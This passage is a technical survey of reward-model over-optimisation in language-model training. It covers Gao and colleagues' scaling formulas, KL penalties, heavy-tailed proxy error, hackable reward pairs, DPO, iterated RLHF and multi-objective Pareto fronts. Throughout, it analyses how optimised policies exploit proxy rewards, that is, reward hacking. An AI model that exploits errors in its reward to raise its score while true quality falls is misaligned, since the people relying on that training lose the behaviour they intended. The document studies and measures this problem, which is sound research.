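| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
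| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The exponential makes the best KL budget for reinforcement learning hard to estimate. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of 20. If $b$ is 10% smaller, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 35, an increase of about 75%. The same change in $b$ increases the KL divergence at the best-of-$n$ peak by only 23%.

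Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores grew by almost the same amount.

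Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same effect, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't suit the other. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

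### What the KL penalty bought

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy was the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

The penalised runs reached higher proxy scores at a given divergence, as theory predicts. But their gold scores were no higher, so the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

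The result comes from one set-up, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already slows the policy's drift by limiting each update, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit led to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

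The derivation uses a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each response is admissible, meaning relevant to that prompt, with probability $p$. Without knowing the rewards or the prompt, the developer picks $M$ pairs of responses for annotators to compare. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards either, so its average reward is $\mu$. Let $\Delta$ be the trained policy's average gain over $\mu$. The proof bounds $\Delta$ first in terms of the budget and then in terms of the data.

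The first bound uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a distribution $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Take $Q$ to be the starting policy, $P$ the trained policy and $f = t(R - \mu)$ for some $t > 0$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen response. Because $R$ is normal under the starting policy, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and so

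$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the second bound, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of those others is still $\mu$. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, the largest value of $R - \mu$ among the compared responses that are admissible, or zero if none is positive. On average there are at most $2pM$ such responses, and replacing the maximum by a sum gives

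$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ leads to the same expression as before, with $\log(1 + 2pM)$ in place of $K$. Together the two bounds give

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The bound holds for noisy labels too, and for any way of fitting the reward model. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to it. If annotators compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, the policy can choose the highest-ranked admissible response. Its gain then has the same form as the bound, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1 + 2pM)$ and a smaller constant.

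The bound suggests letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses achievable gains, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy without raising the ceiling set by the data. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies adding only about 0.69 to the budget, and multiplying it by 100 justifies adding about 4.6. The rule doesn't give the budget's starting level, because $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody measures. It also describes an ideal optimiser, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than an ideal optimiser would.

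Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons per prompt. They recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$ on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, then repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ as in the penalised optimum.

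They then fitted the peak gold reward linearly against several functions of $M$. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and $M$ itself 57.1%. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the exact ones, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variance, though $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

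So the evidence is strong for some kind of logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. $\log M$ only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, so a square root is nearly a straight line. Each fit also uses only ten reward models. With exact labels, the square root did fit better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin. The experiment involved no policy training, and it used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer could not do.

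### Why the true reward falls

The theorem explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. If the proxy scored each response at exactly its expected true reward given the comparisons, every policy's expected proxy reward would equal its expected true reward, and raising one would raise the other. Aouad and colleagues use this ideal proxy to show that a developer can approach the bound. The true reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some of the responses the policy moves towards.

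Selecting high scores also selects errors in the policy's favour, but that alone need not cause a fall. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero, a response with proxy score $s$ has an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a response that scores 3 has an average true reward of 2.4, and one that scores 6 has an average of 4.8. The score overstates the true reward by more as it rises, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else caused the declines they observed.

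Gao and colleagues expect most of the coefficient $b$ to come from optimising the policy into regions where the reward model had no training data. Suppose longer answers were always better among the responses that annotators compared. The reward model may then score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where readers benefit. This explanation fits with $b$ shrinking as reward models get larger, but they did not test it separately.

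The KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is no better than the starting policy's. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward.

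For example, suppose the error is independent of the true reward and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. Consider a policy that follows the starting policy most of the time but, with probability $\varepsilon$, picks a response whose error exceeds $t$. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\varepsilon \ln t^2$. With $t = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the divergence is at most 0.18 and the proxy reward rises by about 200. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the divergence is at most 0.03 and the proxy reward rises by about 2,000. The true reward stays the same in both cases. However large the penalty coefficient is, some policy of this kind gains more proxy reward than it loses to the KL penalty.

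An exponential tail rules this out, because the divergence needed to reach a response grows in proportion to its error. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future rewards may differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. A score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, has no tail, but a policy can still over-optimise it in other ways.

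### One peak or several

A developer looking for the best amount of optimisation would like to know that the true reward has only one peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem to this effect. It concerns methods with a single strength setting $\theta$, such as $n$ in best-of-$n$. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of the selected response's proxy score $x$. The theorem has three premises:

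- For any two settings $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(x)/p_{\theta_1}(x)$ strictly increases with $x$, so a stronger setting shifts probability towards higher scores.
- The derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ exists, is continuous in $x$ and strictly increases with $x$.
- The true reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

If the premises hold, the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to $\theta$ changes sign at most once, so the expected true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Best-of-$n$ satisfies the first two premises. If the starting policy's proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ has density $nx^{n-1}$. For $n_2 > n_1$, the ratio of the two densities is proportional to $x^{n_2 - n_1}$, and the derivative of the log density with respect to $n$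 is $1/n + \ln x$, both of which increase with $x$.

However, the third premise is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses with proxy scores below 0.5 or between 0.99 and 0.9999, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-$n$ then falls from 0.51 at $n = 1$ to 0.08 at $n = 5$, rises to 0.90 at $n = 1{,}000$ and falls again to almost zero at $n = 100{,}000$. The proof relies on a result about averaging one fixed function under different densities, but the function that Khalaf and colleagues average changes with $\theta$.

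For best-of-$n$, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. This is plausible if, for example, the proxy is reliable up to some score and misleading above it. A developer who can't assume this may mistake a dip for the start of a permanent decline. In the example, anyone who stopped at $n = 5$ would miss the much higher reward at $n = 1{,}000$.

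Even for a single learned reward, the peak is hard to find without true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs a sample of true rewards, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the peak in advance. A later section examines attempts to estimate it for several rewards at once.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

In 2022, Joar Skalse and others addressed whether an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimise without limit, using a definition that applies to any two rewards. A pair is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as showing that unhackability is very restrictive, since two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

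For a single prompt with all stochastic policies available, the proof is short. List each reward's values for the possible responses as a vector and subtract its mean, which gives $u$ for the proxy and $v$ for the true reward. Neither is zero unless that reward is the same for every response. Start from a policy that gives every response some probability and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction

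$$\delta = \frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The entries of $\delta$ sum to zero, so the result is still a valid policy. The proxy reward changes in proportion to $\|u\|(1 - c)$ and the true reward in proportion to $-\|v\|(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. The proxy therefore rises and the true reward falls unless $c = 1$. When $c = 1$, the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, so the two rank all policies identically.

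Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.4. A policy that gives the best response 45% of the time and the worst 55% of the time scores 0.45 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The proxy would be unhackable if the developer could choose only among policies that always give the same response.

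Hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the example, fully optimising the proxy would produce a policy that always gives the best response, which also maximises the true reward. Whether over-optimisation happens depends on which policies training passes through and where it stops.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

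Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Since the KL-penalised optimum determines the reward up to a constant, DPO writes the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood in terms of the policy itself. Developers then minimise the result directly on recorded comparisons:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

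In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms over-optimise too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. With all three methods, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a wide KL budget did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass.

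IPO trains towards a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response rather than an ever larger one. It was less prone to over-optimisation, and with the largest model it showed little or none. The smallest models did worst. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help but that policy size hardly matters. These results need not conflict, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and reward model.

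Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't favour either one. The results also suggest that checking how accurately the implied reward predicts preferences, which is common practice, is of little use. Within each model size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries.

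### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on its current responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues derived what their reinforcement learning formula predicts for this. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. The total gain is then

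$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d \ln k$. Setting the slope to zero puts the new peak at $k\,e^{a/b - 1}$, so its distance and height are both proportional to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expected this to stop holding when rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF and found much smaller benefits. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward fell below that of the starting policy once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at high divergence. Most methods improved little after the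 third round, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

The best variant trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted from the original policy in every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy comes closer to the assumptions behind the formula, but it worked much worse. Policies that over-optimised this way often failed to recover, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

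Part of the benefit comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, with no more data. So it matters which responses annotators compare, as well as how many. The bound by Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the developer picks the pairs without information about the rewards. Whether comparisons collected during training can beat logarithmic growth is still unknown.

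## Why a Pareto-optimal policy on the proxies can be dominated in truth

Even if training finds a policy that is Pareto-optimal on several proxy rewards, another available policy may be better on every true reward. This can happen with a small KL budget, before any reward is over-optimised, and when each proxy closely tracks its own true reward.

### Two sets of values for one set of policies

*Which Preferences to Train On?* distinguishes the Pareto set, which consists of policies, from the Pareto front, which consists of their values. With learned objectives, each policy has both proxy rewards and true rewards. For the policies that are Pareto-optimal on the proxies within some KL budget, the proxy rewards form the proxy front and the true rewards are the realised points. The true front consists of the values of the policies that would be Pareto-optimal if training could use the true rewards.

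Realised points never lie beyond the true front, because the same policies are available whether the developer optimises the proxies or the true objectives. A realised point may fall short of the true front because the proxies contain errors that no choice of weights removes. It may also be dominated by another realised point, in which case the developer could have trained a better policy on the same reward models by choosing different weights.

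### A model that can be solved exactly

Suppose a prompt has a very large number of possible responses. Let $r$ be the vector of a response's true rewards and $s$ the vector of its proxy rewards, and suppose $r$ and $s$ are jointly normal with mean zero under the starting policy. For weights $w$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $e^{t \cdot s}$ and renormalises them, where $t = w/\beta$.

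Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the proxies. Their density is proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2} s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}$, and multiplying it by $e^{t \cdot s}$ and completing the square gives a normal density centred at $\Sigma t$. For the true rewards, split $r$ into $\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)\,\Sigma^{-1} s$, the part that the proxies predict, and a remainder that is independent of the proxies. Tilting doesn't affect the remainder, and it moves the predicted part by $\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma t$. Hence

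$$\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \Sigma\, t, \qquad \mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, s)\, t.$$

The log ratio of the new policy to the old is $t \cdot s - \frac{1}{2} t^\top \Sigma t$. Its average under the new policy is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = t^\top \Sigma t - \tfrac{1}{2} t^\top \Sigma t = \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{Var}(t \cdot s).$$

With a single reward and a KL budget of $K$, the proxy gain is $\sqrt{2K}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. The true gain is $\sqrt{2K}$ times the true reward's standard deviation, times the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. When that correlation is 1, the true gain equals the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived from the KL budget.

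### Independent error

Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the proxy adds an independent error with variance 1, so the proxy has variance 2. A KL budget of 2 then allows $t = \sqrt{2}$, since $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot t^2 = 2$. The proxy rises by $2t = 2.83$ and the true reward by $t = 1.41$. With an exact reward, the same budget would allow $t = 2$ and a true gain of 2. The proxy gain is therefore twice the true gain, and the true gain is about 71% of what the budget could have achieved.

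With several objectives, independent error also changes which weights a developer should use. Suppose all the true rewards and errors are independent of one another. Objective $i$ has true variance $v_i$ and error variance $e_i$, and people want weights $w_i$ on the true rewards. The developer has to maximise $\sum_i w_i v_i t_i$ while keeping $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i + e_i)\, t_i^2$ equal to $K$. At the maximum, the derivatives of these two sums are proportional, so

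$$t_i \;\propto\; w_i \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_i + e_i}.$$

A proxy's reliability is the fraction of its variance that comes from the true reward. The efficient proxy weight is the desired weight times the reliability.

For example, suppose people care equally about two objectives whose true variances are both 1. The first proxy is exact and the second has an error variance of 1, so their reliabilities are 1 and 0.5. With a KL budget of 2, equal proxy weights give a true gain of 1.15 on each objective. Weights in the ratio 2:1 give gains of 1.63 and 0.82, which raises the sum from 2.31 to 2.45. If both proxies were exact, the sum could reach 2.83.

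Independent error lowers the whole set of realised points and makes a given set of weights select the wrong trade-off, but no realised point dominates another. Correcting for this error is hard because nobody observes the variance of a true reward. A proxy that already equals the expected true reward given the available evidence needs no correction.

### Error that depends on another objective

Now let the first objective be helpfulness and the second brevity. Brevity is exact, because a program can count words. The helpfulness reward model favours long answers, as many reward models do. Assume that true helpfulness $r_1$ and true brevity $r_2$ are independent with variance 1, and that

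$$s_1 = r_1 - 0.5\, r_2, \qquad s_2 = r_2.$$

The helpfulness proxy correlates at 0.89 with true helpfulness, so on its own it would look like a good reward model. The table shows the optimal policies for several weights, each at a KL divergence of 2. Each pair lists helpfulness first.

| Weight on helpfulness proxy | Proxy rewards | True rewards | Dominated in truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.24, −0.89) | (1.79, −0.89) | yes |
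| 0.8 | (2.18, −0.49) | (1.94, −0.49) | yes |
| 2/3 | (2.00, 0.00) | (2.00, 0.00) | no |
| 0.5 | (1.34, 0.89) | (1.79, 0.89) | no |
| 0 | (−1.00, 2.00) | (0.00, 2.00) | no |

Neither the policy in the first row nor the one in the third dominates the other on the proxies, because the first scores 0.24 higher on helpfulness and 0.89 lower on brevity. But the third is better on both true objectives. Even a developer who cares only about helpfulness should put a third of the weight on brevity, because this cancels the reward model's bias towards length.

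Substituting the definitions of the proxies shows what went wrong:

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 = w_1 r_1 + (w_2 - 0.5\, w_1)\, r_2.$$

Training with proxy weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has the same effect as training on the true rewards with weights of 0.8 and −0.2. The theorem that a weighted sum yields a Pareto-optimal policy requires positive weights, so it does not apply to the true rewards here. The effective weight on true brevity is negative whenever the helpfulness proxy has more than two thirds of the weight. Below two thirds, both effective weights are positive and the theorem applies to the true rewards, whether or not they are normally distributed.

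Whether realised points are dominated depends on the sign of the dependence. If the helpfulness proxy were $r_1 + 0.5\, r_2$, which favours short answers, every effective weight would be positive and no realised point would be dominated. But no positive weights could reach the part of the true front between (2, 0) and (1.79, 0.89), the true rewards at full weight on helpfulness.

Checking each proxy separately doesn't reveal the problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a normally distributed goal and error without assuming that they are independent. If the goal has the larger variance, pushing the proxy up also pushes the goal up. The helpfulness proxy easily meets this condition, since its error has a variance of 0.25. But the condition concerns only true helpfulness, so checking it doesn't detect the harm to brevity.

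The same paper finds that a more positive covariance between goal and error makes the error account for more of the proxy, which lowers the goal at a given proxy score. At a given KL divergence, however, it raises the goal. With a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, raising the covariance from 0 to 0.5 lowers the goal's share of the proxy gain from 67% to 60%. But the true gain at a KL divergence of 2 rises from 1.63 to 1.90, because high proxy scores become easier to reach. Which of two reward models looks better can therefore depend on whether the experimenter fixes the proxy score or the KL divergence.

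### The same penalty buys different distances

The table holds the KL divergence fixed. Developers who sweep over weights usually fix $\beta$ instead. With independent proxies that all have variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2} \sum_i w_i^2.$$

For two objectives, the sum of squared weights is 1 when one proxy has all the weight and 0.5 when the weights are equal. The single-objective policy therefore has twice the KL divergence of the balanced one. With $n$ objectives, it has $n$ times the KL divergence of the balanced policy.

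Suppose both proxies are exact, their variance is 1 and $\beta = 0.5$. A single-objective policy reaches a reward of 2 on its objective at a divergence of 2. The balanced policy reaches (1, 1) at a divergence of 1, and at a divergence of 2 it would reach (1.41, 1.41). The policies from a sweep at fixed $\beta$ lie on a straight line, whereas policies with equal divergence would lie on an arc that bulges outward. The sweep therefore makes balanced policies look worse than they are. The policies at the two ends are also the first to reach responses unlike any in the reward models' training data.

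### What the linear model omits

In the Gaussian model, every true reward changes in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ throughout training. A reward that rises at first never falls later, so the model doesn't include over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores are roughly linear in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and they interpret the gap between that slope and the coefficient $a$ in their formulas as the loss from independent error. The Gaussian model includes this gap, but the coefficient $b$, which makes the true reward start to fall in their formulas, is zero in it.

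The average true reward can rise and then fall under tilting when the set of responses is finite. For example, suppose three equally likely responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. Tilting first moves probability away from the worst response, and the average true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.69 at about $\beta = 0.3$. Once the worst response has almost disappeared, further tilting moves probability from the second response to the first, and the average true reward falls back towards 0.50. This reversal occurs even though the initial correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.82.

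*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the mismatch between a proxy and a true reward as the angle between them. A developer who can bound this angle can stop training before any true reward within the bound starts to fall. The rule assumes the worst case, so it may stop training while the actual true reward is still rising. With the reward model that favours length, stopping early can only make the loss smaller, because true brevity falls from the first step when that proxy has all the weight.

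The Gaussian model also assumes that the proxy's error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error can defeat a KL penalty, and they obtained a similar result for policies that keep only responses above a high proxy score. The steady gains in the Gaussian model therefore can't be taken for granted under either method.

These omissions make the realised points worse than the model predicts. The domination in the table needs none of them.

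### Convergence guarantees on learned rewards

Some recent guarantees concern the proxy front, though this is not stated. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) presents PAMA, an algorithm that optimises pre-trained reward models and converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every proxy. In the brevity example, the policy with full weight on helpfulness has this property among policies at the same KL divergence, yet moving a little weight to brevity would improve both true rewards.

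Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, split a learned preference score into several dimensions. They note that the combined update favours a balanced policy over one that exploits a single dimension when the exploiter's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on that one. The same condition holds for any weighted sum, and it compares learned scores rather than true rewards. For the first and third rows of the table, the condition fails once the helpfulness proxy has more than 79% of the weight, and the sum then favours the policy that is worse on both true rewards.

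### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed a less compute-intensive way to trace a front than training one policy for each set of weights. They fine-tune one network per proxy reward, all from the same pre-trained network, and then average the networks' parameters. With two networks $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a new network $(1 - \lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$ without further training. The developer picks $\lambda$ afterwards by testing the averaged networks on validation samples.

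There is no general reason to expect that averaging the parameters of two neural networks will work. Rame and colleagues' working hypotheses are that each reward of an averaged network is at least the average of the separate networks' rewards, and that the averaged networks together cover the Pareto front. They can prove an approximate version if each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, an assumption that is reasonable when fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little.

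The loss then depends on $M$, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter. Suppose each specialised network beats the other by the same amount on its own reward. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best averaged network falls short of the optimum by at most 3% of that amount when $M = 2$ and 17% when $M = 10$. It matches the optimum when the curvatures are equal. The bound gets looser as the rewards conflict more, and Rame and colleagues expect less favourable results for fully antagonistic rewards.

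They also prove a lemma about misspecified rewards. If the second hypothesis holds and the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxies with non-negative weights, some averaged network is optimal for that user. The brevity example satisfies the condition on the reward, because $r_1 = s_1 + 0.5\, s_2$. A user who judged the averaged networks by true helpfulness would choose one that gave some weight to brevity. The lemma doesn't cover independent error, because no weighted sum of the proxies can remove it. It also doesn't apply to the reward model that favours short answers, where recovering true helpfulness would take a negative weight.

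The published fronts for language models don't test this. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on pairs of reward models, for example one for the completeness of a news summary and one for its factuality. They used the same two reward models to score the results on new text, so the axes show proxy rewards. By these scores, averaging model weights did about as well as separate training runs. The area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate runs on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts.

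Their image-captioning experiment comes closer to an independent check. They trained one network on BLEU1 and another on ROUGE, two measures of word overlap with human-written captions, then scored averages of the two networks on other measures too. The averages scored better than both original networks, even on measures that no weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE can express. But all these measures compare a caption with the same reference captions, so they probably share errors.

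### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended direct preference optimisation to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, trains one model for each set of weights but needs no reinforcement learning. Suppose annotators have compared responses on objective 2, and a reward model $\hat r_1$ already exists for objective 1. Put weight $w$ on objective 2 and $1 - w$ on objective 1. As in DPO, the KL-penalised optimum determines the weighted reward up to a constant for each prompt. Solving for $r_2$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels that constant. With $\hat r_1$ in place of the true $r_1$, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

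$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right) - \frac{1 - w}{w}\big(\hat r_1(y_w) - \hat r_1(y_l)\big)\right)\right].$$

The last term is a margin. If the response that annotators preferred on objective 2 scores 2 points lower on objective 1 and the weights are equal, the term adds 2 inside $\sigma$. The loss is then already small, and training pushes the policy less strongly towards that response.

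Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of true rewards. In practice, errors in $\hat r_1$ affect the optimum with weight $1 - w$, as they would in reinforcement learning, and errors in the comparisons affect it with weight $w$. The method takes less compute than reinforcement learning (4.0 GPU hours per model against 13.8 on a safety task), but the realised points can still be dominated.

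The published fronts use three different kinds of axes:

- For a synthetic safety task, two existing reward models served as the truth. Zhou and colleagues relabelled 10,000 examples with them, trained on the new labels and scored the results with the same two models. As in the experiments with a gold reward model, these axes show true rewards by construction.
- For the safety task with real human labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each response was better than the starting model's. These judges are independent of the training rewards, though they are not people.
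- For long answers to factual questions, the axes are the reward models used in training.

MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning in all three cases. In the third, Zhou and colleagues left the best-of-$n$ sampling baseline out of the main results because the axes were the same reward models it used to select responses. It scored far above everything else, and they called it an unfair oracle. Reinforcement learning also optimises the reward models that grade it, but less directly.

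The synthetic task could have shown how often a policy trained to be optimal on the proxies is dominated in truth. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch, but to make the plots clearer they omitted results that were not on any Pareto front, so the plots don't show the dominated policies. Separately, choosing the best of many noisy measurements makes a front look better than it is.

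### Counting the images that improve on every reward

Averages can hide a conflict between rewards, because large gains on some outputs can offset losses on others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts individual outputs instead. Its joint domination rate is the share of generated images that score higher than the starting model's image on every reward, and its joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward.

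Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an image generator, with four reward models. On two datasets of human preferences, the reward models' accuracies were 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS, 88% for ICT and 88% for HP. When the team trained on CLIP alone, the other three could be used to check the results. After 400 steps, scores had risen by 7.3% on CLIP and 6.2% on ICT, but had fallen by 2.8% on HPS and 4.4% on HP.

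The PG-OT method first generates 50 images per prompt and keeps the reward vectors that no other image dominates as the target for that prompt. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, then assigns dominated images to target points, and training reduces the distance between them. At regular intervals, GPT-4o checks the images for known signs of exploitation, such as over-saturated colours. If it finds any, it removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. From step 800, training used only ICT and HP and took its targets from the best images generated so far.

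| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 26.59% | 12.68% | 3.19% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Averaged networks, equal weights | 27.02% | 11.15% | 3.74% |
| PG-OT | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The weighted sum weights ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS in the ratio 2:3:2:3. PG-OT did best on all three measures, but only about one in six of its images improved on all four rewards. These rates also measure improvement on proxies, because training used all four reward models. The first column is the least independent because it uses the two reward models that PG-OT kept to the end.

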